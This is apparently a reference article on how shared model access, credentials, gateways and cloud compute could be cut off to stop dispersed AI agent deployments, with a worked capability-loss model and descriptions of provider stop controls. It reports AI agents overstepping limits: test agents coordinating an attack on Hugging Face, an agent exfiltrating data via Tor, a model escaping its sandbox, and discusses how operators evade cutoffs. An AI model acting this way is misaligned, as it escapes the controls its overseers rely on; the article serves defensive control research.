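# Cutting off shared compute, credentials and model access to dispersed AI agent deployments

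## What a dispersed agent deployment runs on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a command line. Companies use agents to write code, look up records and fill in forms, often with little supervision. A dispersed deployment is a set of many agents running across different machines, accounts or operators, so that losing any one machine doesn't stop them all. These agents may have no common owner, but they tend to rely on the same suppliers: a few companies that run the strongest models, a few cloud companies that rent out machines, and the login systems that check whether software may use a service. If one of these suppliers cuts off service, many agents could lose abilities at once, including agents that nobody has located. Whether this works depends on what an agent needs at each moment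 and who supplies it.

### One step of one agent

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model and a harness. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Bolin (2026) explains that loop for Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Suppose a factory has given a similar agent the job of ordering a spare part for a pump.

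The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, tool descriptions and the task. It sends the prompt over the internet to a model provider, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. The request carries a credential, meaning a key, token or password that proves a program may use a service. Some operators route the request through a gateway, a service that forwards requests from agents to model providers and often stores keys for several of them. The provider then runs the model on the prompt to produce output. Engineers call this inference, and the agent needs it for every decision.

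The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a search of the factory's maintenance records. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness makes the call, and the records system requires a separate credential. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* summarises August 2026 advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which tells organisations to consider several kinds of credential: API keys (which identify a program to a service), OAuth grants (with which a user lets one service act in another), SSH keys (for logging in to remote machines) and sessions that are already logged in. The harness adds the search result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the provider. The model may then call the ordering system, which requires another credential. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times before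 it finishes.

An agent needs fresh inference for every decision, so if it loses its provider, it stalls at the next step, whatever machine it is on. It keeps its progress, though. Codex, for example, sends the full history with each request instead of relying on OpenAI to keep it, and its users can point it at any other service that accepts requests in the same format. Revocation makes a credential or permission invalid before it would have expired, but, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out, it does not cancel a request that the agent has already submitted. The factory's order may still go through after the credential is revoked, and whoever revoked the credential may not know whether the order did.

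Codex runs on the user's own computer, whereas Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that splits an agent into a session (a log of everything that has happened), a harness and a sandbox (the environment where the model's code runs). Each can fail without taking the others down. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. A proxy fetches credentials for outside tools from a vault and makes the calls, so the harness never handles them. Anthropic designed it this way to keep credentials away from the code that the model writes. Killing the harness alone does little to stop such an agent, but the company that hosts the service has access to the model, the harness, the log and the vault.

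### The layers and who controls them

Outside a hosted service of that kind, the points at which somebody could cut an agent off rarely belong to one party.

| Layer | What the agent gets from it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The next decision | The model provider, or the gateway if there is one |
| Credential for the model | Permission to call the provider | The provider that issued it, or the account holder |
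| Credentials for tools | The power to act in mail, records, code and ordering systems | The service that issued each one, the account holder, or the employer's login system |
| Rented machines | A place to run the harness and, for operators who run their own model, AI chips | The compute provider, a company that rents out machines |
| Harness software | The loop, the tools and the memory | The operator, or the host of a hosted service |
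| Network | The connection to all the other layers | The operator's network staff, the internet or hosting company, and each site that the agent contacts |
| Payment | Continued service | Banks and card companies, the supplier's billing department, and the account holder |

Of these parties, harness developers have the weakest hold, because they cannot take back a harness that other people have already copied. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025, and 7 of them had an open-source framework or harness. The Substack writer rickhigh adds SpaceXAI's Grok Build and DeepSeek Harness, both under licences that let anyone copy the code, and notes that users can run Grok Build on their own inference.

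Model access is much more concentrated. Almost all the products in the index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, a shared dependency that Staufer and colleagues describe as a potential single point of failure. Operators with enough computing power can avoid this dependency by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. No model provider can then cut off their access, but if they rent the computing power, the compute provider can withdraw it.

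An issuer can easily withdraw credentials if it knows which ones to withdraw. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends registering every agent with a unique identifier, an owner, an operator and an issuer. A responder would then know whom to call. Registration helps with operators who want their agents to be traceable, but not all operators do.

Cutting off an agent's funding probably works more slowly. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists an exhausted budget among the conditions that end an agent's loop, but an agent with money in its account keeps going until the money runs out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms to prevent a rogue AI system from spreading and accumulating resources.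 Checks at sign-up would do less about resources the system already had.

### Businesses, criminals and agents outside their instructions

Who wants a cutoff, and who tries to get round it, depends on who is running the agents and why.

Businesses run the first population. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025 that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. A business that discovers a fault in its agent normally wants to stop the agent, and 20 of the 30 products in the index had a documented way to pause or stop. Four that acted autonomously had none, and some enterprise platforms offered only a way to stop every agent at once. Businesses are also the bystanders most likely to be affected when somebody cuts off a shared resource for another reason. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, argues in ITPro's *Preparing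 for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller firms would suffer most, since they are more likely to depend on the same frontier models and have less money to pay for several.

Criminals and hostile states run the second. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) describes cases in which people have used agents to cause deliberate harm, among them a large cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. It also cites a test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 34.7% of the harmful web tasks it was given. These operators expect to lose accounts and have strong reason to replace them. Some also avoid paying for inference through LLMjacking, which means using stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. An incident at OpenCode, whose hosted service stored users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, appears to be an example. The details here are third-hand, from Lebanon24's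 *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of a vendor-sponsored article on BleepingComputer. OpenCode told 1.4% of the service's users that their keys had leaked, and some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can revoke it, and it does so at the request of the account holder, who may not know the key has leaked.

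The third population consists of agents acting outside their operator's intent. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA formally defined this as a control incident. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions directed by the operator or an adversary don't count as uninstructed, so an agent that obeys malicious text on a web page falls outside the definition.

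Evidence on dispersed agent deployments comes mostly from laboratories. An executive of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of them reached an outside party. The largest took place in July, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. All of these agents had one operator, which also developed the model, so they were an easier case for a cutoff than the same number of agents spread over hundreds of unrelated customers.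 No disclosed incident comes close to that level of dispersal.

The populations are hard to tell apart during an incident. A business agent that a criminal has hijacked with planted instructions has a legitimate owner and credentials but a hostile purpose. According to the article that Lebanon24 summarized, nobody usually knows an agent's intent at that moment. Investigators do have its identity, permissions and record of actions, and they can revoke its credentials on that basis before they determine the motive.

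### Why cut a shared layer

Commercial products and laboratories have controls for stopping agents they already know about. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that no single off switch covers the rest, because a company can turn off individual servers but strong AI systems run across many machines. As Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point explained to ITPro, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

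Finding every part of a dispersed deployment is hard. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that tracing rogue systems to their hardware may be "effectively impossible", particularly if copies run on consumer computers or a network of hijacked machines. The websites that agents visit are not much help, since only 7 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined published stable identifying details for their traffic, and 6 explicitly imitated an ordinary person's browser. Detection depends heavily on how much the operator can see. When an agent under test at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began sending data out through the anonymity network Tor on 28 July 2026, the institute's own monitoring flagged it and staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by the OpenAI agents without knowing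 where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems.

Responders can avoid searching for each agent by targeting a layer that the agents share. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its containment doctrine on this approach. Under that doctrine, responders should target the infrastructure that an out-of-control system needs to operate, from data centres and networks to power supply. They need not destroy the system at this stage, so long as it can no longer act freely. The same reasoning applies to accounts and keys. A provider that refuses service to a set of accounts stops every agent that depends on them, whatever country the harness runs in.

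Responders still need to know which provider, and preferably which accounts, the agents are using, or else cut off everybody. This is usually easier than finding machines, because the requests pass through the provider's own servers, but a gateway can make it harder by sending many customers' requests under one key. Perez notes that control over agents lies with many actors, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Jason Rebholz, who heads the agent-security company Evoke Security, goes further in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, comparing a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally. Rebholz advises companies to control their own agents and defend against everybody else's, which is sound advice for a company with no power over the shared layers. Model providers and cloud companies do have that power, and Rebholz's objection does not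 show that they would fail if they used it.

Whether responders should cut off a resource depends on how much capability the agents would lose, how quickly, for how long and who would be harmed. The agents lose much capability only if the resource is a critical dependency, meaning that its loss lowers their capability and nobody can replace it within the time that matters. Nine of the 30 products in the index let users choose among model providers, and those users may hardly notice the loss of one. Speed depends on the propagation delay, the time between a revocation order and every server refusing the credential. Duration depends on the fallback, which is the next-best resource that an agent or its operator turns to, and on what responders do in the meantime. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings the original problem back.

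Cutting off a shared resource can cause collateral loss, meaning harm to legitimate users who depend on it. That was nearly the whole effect in June 2026, when the US government, without specifying its legal authority, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages until Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1. In August, a University of Surrey white paper, introduced in the university's press release *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), counted the episode among the threats to Britain's ability to protect its own networks, because defenders there had come to rely on models that another government could withdraw.

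## Which dependencies are critical

The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 did not affect any other Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An agent running on Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic still sold, and probably get most of the same work done. The best option an agent has left after the cut determines whether a dependency is critical, so Fable 5 was not critical just because it was popular.

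### Counting what a cut removes

A simple model helps with the counting. It is an illustration made for this reference, with invented numbers.

Suppose that each deployment (here, one operator's agent or group of agents) has one or more routes to a working model. A route might be an account with a provider, a second account with a rival, or a model on the operator's own machines. Each route has a quality q between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the agent works as well as it would on the best model and 0 means that it can't work at all. A deployment's capability is the q of the best route it has left, or 0 if it has none. For the whole population:

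loss = 1 − (total capability after the cut ÷ total capability before the cut)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deployments, 600 use provider A at q = 1 and have no other route. Another 250 use A at q = 1, but their software switches automatically to provider B, at q = 0.9, if A fails. The remaining 150 run their own model at q = 0.6.

| Cut | 600 on A only | 250 on A, with B as fallback | 150 on their own model | Total | Share of original |
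|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 250 | 90 | 940 | 100% |
| B only | 600 | 250 | 90 | 940 | 100% |
| A only | 0 | 225 | 90 | 315 | 34% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 10% |

Cutting B alone achieves nothing because nobody is using it yet. Cutting A alone removes 625 points, and cutting both removes 850. Anyone who tested targets one at a time would therefore rank B last, even though cutting it after A removes another 225 points. To get that further reduction, responders need two competing companies to act, and the second must act before the 250 operators find a third route.

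Operators can also rebuild. If 500 of the 850 deployments that lost both providers then set up their own model at q = 0.6, they recover 300 points and the total climbs back to 390, or 41% of the original. That is more than the 315 left by cutting A alone, so responders would do better to cut one provider and keep operators from replacing it than to cut both and let operators rebuild. Even if all 850 moved to their own model, the total would reach only 600, or 64%, and a weaker model would lower that maximum.

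Let d be a drop in capability that is large enough to matter, and T the period for which it must last. A resource is a critical dependency of a deployment if withdrawing it lowers the deployment's capability by at least d and the operator cannot reduce the drop to less than d within T. The same definition applies to a set of resources. In the example, with d = 0.5 and T = one day, A is critical for the 600, assuming that they need longer than a day to set up a model of their own. For the 250, who lose only 0.1 without A, A and B are critical together but neither is critical alone. If T is a month, A may not be critical even for the 600, because they could move to their own model in that time and would then be down by only 0.4.

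The model treats ten agents at 0.1 as equal to one agent at 1, which is wrong for any job that a single agent must finish. Its results also depend on what q measures. If q were the chance of getting a single step right, an agent at 0.9 that needed twenty correct steps in a row would succeed only 12% of the time, and the 250 deployments on B would be almost as badly off as the 600. So q should measure success on whole tasks. Finally, the model assumes that A and B share no dependencies. If both rent machines from the same cloud company, that company can cut off both at once.

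### Delay and replacement

A cut prevents no harm until it takes effect:

delay before effect = detection + decision + propagation

Detection lasts from the agents' first harmful act until somebody notices it and works out which resource the agents are using. Decision is the time people then take to agree on a cut. The last term is the propagation delay, which depends on how the issuer distributes and checks its credentials. The benefit lasts until operators replace what they lost or the danger passes for other reasons. Multiplying the loss by that period gives a rough measure of the work the cut prevented.

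Suppose all 1,000 deployments belong to a campaign that would otherwise run for 48 hours. The last column below gives the work prevented, measured in hours of the whole population's normal output.

| Cut | Takes effect | Operators replace it | Loss | Work prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | After 1 hour | Not within the 48 hours | 66% | 31 hours |
| A and B | After 24 hours | Not within the 48 hours | 90% | 22 hours |
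| A and B | After 1 hour | Fully, 6 hours later | 90% | 5 hours |
| A, then B | After 1 hour and 24 hours | Not within the 48 hours | 66%, then 90% | 37 hours |

The partial cut that takes effect in an hour prevents more work than the near-total cut a day later, and nearly six times as much as the quick, near-total cut that operators work around the same day. Cutting A at once and adding B when its owner is ready prevents the most work. However, the first cut warns operators that more may follow and gives them 23 hours to look for another route, which the calculation doesn't include. The calculation also assumes that harm builds up evenly. If the agents can copy a database in their first twenty minutes, a cut that takes effect after an hour won't protect it.

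The Fable 5 episode provides a measurement of part of the delay. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. This was an easy case because the company knew which two models to turn off and didn't have to pick out particular accounts. The company's statement doesn't include times for the government's detection and decision, which came before the letter.

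There is little evidence of what Fable 5's users did in the meantime. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that the company's gateway received 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 to Opus 4.8 by Fable 5's fourth day on sale. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, its daily volume on the gateway went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). This could mean that the earlier users had settled on other models within three weeks, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days before the cutoff, so most teams had had little chance to try it.

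How long a cutoff must last to matter also depends on the agent's job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is a study of agents that organisations were already using, based on a survey and 20 sets of interviews. In the survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and another 17% had no set limit. In 15 of the 20 interview cases, the agents could work in the background, and some handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. A ten-minute cutoff hardly affects such an agent, whether its owner is a legitimate business or a criminal.

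### How concentrated the suppliers are

In the example, 85% of deployments relied on provider A. Nobody has counted real agents by provider, and the available surveys count products, companies, money or text.

The AI Agent Index of Staufer and colleagues found that agents rely heavily on GPT, Claude and Gemini, but this does not hold for Chinese agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Users of some products can switch models, but HubSpot's Breeze Agents chooses the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. The index is a poor guide to the share of running agents that depend on each model, because it counts 30 general-purpose products from prominent developers and leaves out agents that companies built for their own use.

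In *Measuring Agents in Production*, teams in 17 of the 20 interview cases used closed models, which only the developers or their partners can serve. Ten teams named Claude or GPT. The three teams that used open models did so to save money on large volumes of work or because of rules against sharing sensitive data. In the paper's survey, 41% of deployed agents ran on one model and 59% on several, though only 22 respondents answered that question. Using several models is also weak evidence of resilience, because some teams paired a cheap model with an expensive one, which may come from the same company, and others added a speech model that could not replace the main one.

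The interviews also suggest why a fallback might perform badly. Teams build prompts, harnesses and tests around the behaviour of one model, and even switching to a newer model can break a working agent. One team ran old models alongside new ones for this reason. Moving to a rival's model presumably causes at least as much trouble. In the example, B is worth 0.9 only to operators who have already tested their agents on it.

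Two surveys found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take nearly all of what companies spend on AI models, but they disagree about which leads. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives Anthropic 55% of company spending on model access through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, a combined 95%. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies and put OpenAI first with about 56% of model spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Those officers expected to give the same three companies 89% of their model spending in 2026. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, so each firm ranked a company in its own portfolio first. Some of the gap may be real, since Menlo's figures are several months newer and the two firms did not count the same spending.

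Many large companies buy from more than one model provider. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% used three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. But a single agent may still be unable to switch. OpenAI's models were strongest in customer support and Anthropic's in software development, so a company might have one agent on each. Losing either provider would then stop one of the agents.

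Counting customers gives yet another order. In April 2026, payment records from more than 50,000 American businesses that use the spending platform Ramp showed 34.4% paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI (Tech Times, *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time*, 2026). The records don't measure usage, and Ramp's customers lean towards technology firms. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) covers the platforms on which 162 companies mainly build and coordinate their agents. OpenAI's platform had 33%, Google's 24% and Anthropic's 11%. If a company buys Claude from Anthropic but coordinates its agents on another company's platform, losing access to either may stop them.

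Model use looks less concentrated when measured by tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers meter it, than by spending. On Vercel's gateway in July 2026, Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending but 30% of tokens. Four developers of open-weight models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) accounted for 36% of tokens but less than 9% of spending. Menlo found the same pattern across companies, with open models at 19% of usage and 4% of spending. Tokens roughly track how much agents are doing. Spending is closer to the weighted total in the example if customers pay more for models that do better work, although prices also reflect what each seller can charge. In coding, the largest use on the gateway, DeepSeek accounted for nearly a third of tokens and Anthropic for more than four-fifths of spending. Cutting off access to Anthropic's models would probably hurt the hardest coding work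 most and leave much of the routine work running.

The 36% includes models that the four developers serve themselves, so it does not show that these users can do without a provider. A team that calls DeepSeek's service depends on a provider just as a team that calls Claude does, but it has a better fallback because other companies can serve the same model and the team might be able to run it itself.

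Customers can also switch models quickly. DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), and reached a quarter in July. Of the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. These teams are likely to be quicker than most, because they had already chosen a gateway that makes switching a one-line change. By contrast, Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the customer records the monitoring company examined for March 2026, although OpenAI had already retired it from ChatGPT. Operators still using GPT-4o may never have had to practise a switch.

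The market for rented machines is less concentrated than the market for models. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a combined 61%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX's AI business 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave, which specialises in AI computing, 2% each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). These shares cover the whole market, and AI services make up only about a third of it. For the 150 deployments in the example that run their own model, the relevant figure would be each company's share of rented AI chips, which may be quite different. The layers also overlap, since Google sells both Gemini and cloud computing, so a cut at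 Google could affect agents that use another company's model on its machines.

### Gateways as fallbacks and as shared points of failure

A gateway can make an agent less dependent on any one model provider by sending failed requests to another. About 3.5% of requests on Vercel's gateway succeeded only after such a switch, according to its *AI Gateway production index* (2026), which covers traffic up to April 2026. The figure was 5.1% when measured in tokens, because long and complicated requests, the kind agents tend to make, fail more often. Vercel also reports that if a provider fails, traffic spreads across the others within hours.

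Vercel sells the gateway, so it has a commercial interest in advertising this. Its figures also come from ordinary failures such as errors, time-outs and rate limits, when the other providers are working normally and have spare capacity. If access to Anthropic's models were deliberately cut off, up to 30% of the gateway's tokens would have to move to other providers at once, along with all the traffic that reaches Anthropic by other routes. Those providers might not have enough machines to handle it, and might favour their existing customers. Even operators who had prepared could then get much lower quality than the fallback normally gives.

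The extra routes also belong mostly to the largest customers. Teams that made between 1,000 and 10,000 requests in April regularly used an average of three models, while those that made more than 10 million used 35. Teams with fewer than 1,000 requests used at most one. A team's models may all come from a single provider, so even the average of three can overstate the protection. A population of many small operators would look more like the 600 in the example than the 250.

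The gateway then becomes a shared dependency. Fastly's *Managing virtual keys in AI Runtime Control* describes one such product. The customer's administrator creates a "virtual key", which agents use in place of the providers' own keys, and can attach an ordered list of providers to try if the first one fails. If the administrator revokes the virtual key, the gateway stops forwarding requests made with it, so agents using that key can no longer reach any provider on the list through the gateway.

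In the example, suppose all 250 deployments with a fallback can reach A and B only through one gateway. Cutting that gateway alone reduces the total from 940 to 690, or 73% of the original. Cutting both A and the gateway reduces it to 90, the same as cutting A and B, but B can keep serving all its other customers. This is attractive to responders because it replaces a cut at a large provider with one at a smaller intermediary. It works only against operators who have no direct account with B. Some of Vercel's customers bring their own provider keys to the gateway, and if they lose access to it, they may have to do little more than reconnect directly to the provider.

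Attackers can exploit the same concentration. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, note that malicious code in a widely used gateway library would sit in the path of every request, and that a configuration file left exposed on the web can reveal an organisation's provider keys. Criminals who steal a gateway's keys gain access to several providers, as in the OpenCode leak. Their requests would look like those of the customers who own the keys, and revoking the keys would cut off those customers too.

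Cloud companies, agent platforms and model marketplaces are in a similar position between agents and models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI while it is in use, and found that fifteen already had commercial technology behind them. These fifteen are ready only for customers who cooperate or have modest skills. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself, and Ansari treats models on local machines as a gap in coverage. In the example, those are the 150, whose 90 points remain after every cut in the table.

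### The missing numbers

The most important missing figure is the share of running agents that have only one working route (600 in the example). Customer and spending surveys can't supply it, because a company that pays three providers may have agents that can each use only one. Model providers can see how many accounts call them, and gateway companies can see which customers have set up a fallback, but neither can see a customer's other routes. Researchers could ask the people who run the agents, but it would be better to block an agent's main provider for an hour and record how many of its tasks it still finishes, which would also give a value for q.

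Data are also missing on how long operators take to replace a provider after a lasting cutoff. Vercel's rescued requests show that software can switch in moments when a second route is ready. The movement to DeepSeek shows that many teams will change models within a month or two when it saves money. Neither example covers an operator who loses a main provider without warning, has no tested alternative, and finds every rival overloaded.

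These figures all describe paying businesses or survey respondents. A hostile population may have fewer deployments like the 600 that used A alone and more like the 150 that ran their own model, since criminals have reason to keep spare accounts and learn to run their own models. If 300 of the example's 1,000 deployments used A alone, 300 had B as a fallback and 400 ran their own model, their total capability would be 840 before a cut. Cutting A would leave 510, or 61%, compared with 34% in the original example.

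## Cutting off model access

The example treated provider A as either on or off. Real model providers have gentler options and can apply most of them to particular customers, but they need more information to make a more targeted cut. To slow down one operator's agents, a provider must know which account they use, but it can withdraw a model from everyone without knowing anything about the agents.

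### The provider's options

The table runs from the mildest option to the most severe, judged by how many people may lose service.

| Option | What the provider must know | What the agent experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate | Which account to slow down | Errors telling it to wait, then slower service |
| Disable a feature | Which requests or tools are dangerous | A refusal, an answer from a weaker model, or a missing tool |
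| Suspend a key or account | Which key or account the agents use | Every request fails |
| Block a region | Where each request comes from | Every request from that region fails |
| Withdraw a model | The model's name | Requests for that model fail, but others still work |

Suspension affects an individual customer more than losing one model does, because a suspended customer loses every model the provider sells.

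Providers already use rate limits, mainly to share out capacity. Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services as of May 2026. All four publish limits on requests or tokens and send an error to a program that exceeds them. Anthropic allowed customers 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute on its lowest tier, and 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens on its highest numbered tier.

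Moving an account from the top tier to the bottom would severely slow a large fleet but might not affect a single agent. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents on one account, and each agent sends a 15,000-token prompt once a minute. On the bottom tier, the account can send only two such prompts a minute, so each agent gets one step every 50 minutes. A job of 100 steps then takes about three and a half days instead of under two hours. One agent alone on the account would not slow down. A rate limit suits a provider that suspects misuse but isn't sure, because a customer slowed down by mistake loses time but keeps the service.

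A provider can disable part of what a model can do, often with a filter that refuses certain requests. The filter works only if the provider's software inspects those requests. Anthropic filters requests on its own servers and tells the calling program that the model has refused. OpenAI's Moderation API is a separate service that customers call themselves, so a hostile operator can skip it.

An agent can often carry on after a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when Fable 5's improved safety filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. An agent would then take that step with a weaker model and return to Fable 5 for the next. In more than 99% of cases, the filter blocks the specific technique that had worried the US government, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

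Some features are tools that the provider runs. OpenAI offers a ready-made sandbox in which agents can run code, while the other three companies mostly leave customers to build their own, according to Ansari. If OpenAI switched off its sandbox, agents that rely on it could no longer run code there, but this would not affect agents whose harness runs code on the operator's own computer.

Account suspension is a harsher step. Under Anthropic's usage policy, the company's Safeguards Team can slow a customer's requests, then suspend access, then end it permanently. A provider that knows which key the agent uses can disable only that key and leave the customer's other agents running.

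A provider needs records to trace agents to an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, Ansari reports, but approved customers can arrange for it to keep no data. Google keeps such records for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models, including some Claude models that it resells. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention with Fable 5 so it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Without records, a provider has to detect an agent while it is using the model. That is harder when an operator spreads the agents over many accounts, since each account then shows little unusual activity.

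Region controls often determine where inference runs. Anthropic, for example, lets customers keep their inference in the United States. Refusing callers from a particular country is a separate measure, which OpenAI applies to its free tier through a list of supported countries. The provider sees only where a request enters its network, so an agent that connects through a gateway or rented machine in a permitted country may get past the block. Ordinary users in the blocked country, who haven't rerouted their requests, lose access.

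Providers routinely retire old models, and they give customers notice so the customers can switch. A sudden withdrawal leaves customers no time to test a replacement, and their agents stall unless the operator has already set up a fallback. Several bodies may want the power to order such a withdrawal. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Asianet Newsable.

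### How far the off-switch reaches

Ansari groups four measures into one "off-switch" mechanism, coded E7: limiting request rates after misuse, suspending customers, retiring models and shutting down the whole platform. Of the paper's twenty mechanisms, six monitor how people use models, seven check that the evidence is trustworthy, and seven, including E7, restrict use. The fifteen backed by commercial technology get the top score on Ansari's four-point readiness scale. That score means only that at least one major provider uses the technology, and doesn't measure whether the mechanism would satisfy a regulator or withstand a determined attacker.

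The off-switch is among the fifteen, but all four companies have procedures for only part of it, such as Anthropic's suspensions or OpenAI's notice before it retires a model. None of the procedures that Ansari cites covers an emergency shutdown of a whole platform, although the definition of the off-switch includes one.

Ansari assesses how well a mechanism resists four kinds of adversary: the developer of a model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and the fine-tuner who retrains it. Each can have low, medium or high capability, which makes twelve combinations. The off-switch is adequate against two of these, partly effective against five, inadequate against two, and not applicable to the other three. It is ready for use against ordinary users and cooperative deployers, but it fails against a state that runs the model on its own machines and against a highly capable fine-tuner.

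The state escapes because it sends the provider no requests to refuse. If a fine-tuner's retrained model runs on the provider's machines, the provider can still suspend the account. Ansari accepts that controls outside the model can survive retraining but does not count them in these scores, which rate each mechanism as a whole. The score against fine-tuners is therefore probably too pessimistic for cutting off agents, except where fine-tuners host the model themselves.

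These ratings come from published research and company documentation, not from attempts to bypass the controls. A second rater independently checked the readiness scores of seven mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two. The second rater did not check the ratings against adversaries, so those are one researcher's judgement.

### Stop controls at OpenAI, CrowdStrike and MuleSoft

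In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI admitted there had been confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

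OpenAI announced a system for such cases, Control Room, on November 9. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It works in four steps, which Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code asks Control Room for a unique identifier.
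2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room records the job as terminated and the engine refuses its requests.

The check is in the inference engine because OpenAI's research code is scattered and changes often, while the engines follow a few uniform code paths. A faulty or uncooperative job therefore cannot ignore the order and keep generating output. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system caches recent authorisations to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

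The 35-second limit covers only propagation delay. Control Room would not have cleared up the confusion in September about whether to stop, and it does not reverse what an agent has already done. The research process may keep running without model access, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, so a program that the model wrote and started earlier could still be copying files. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm.

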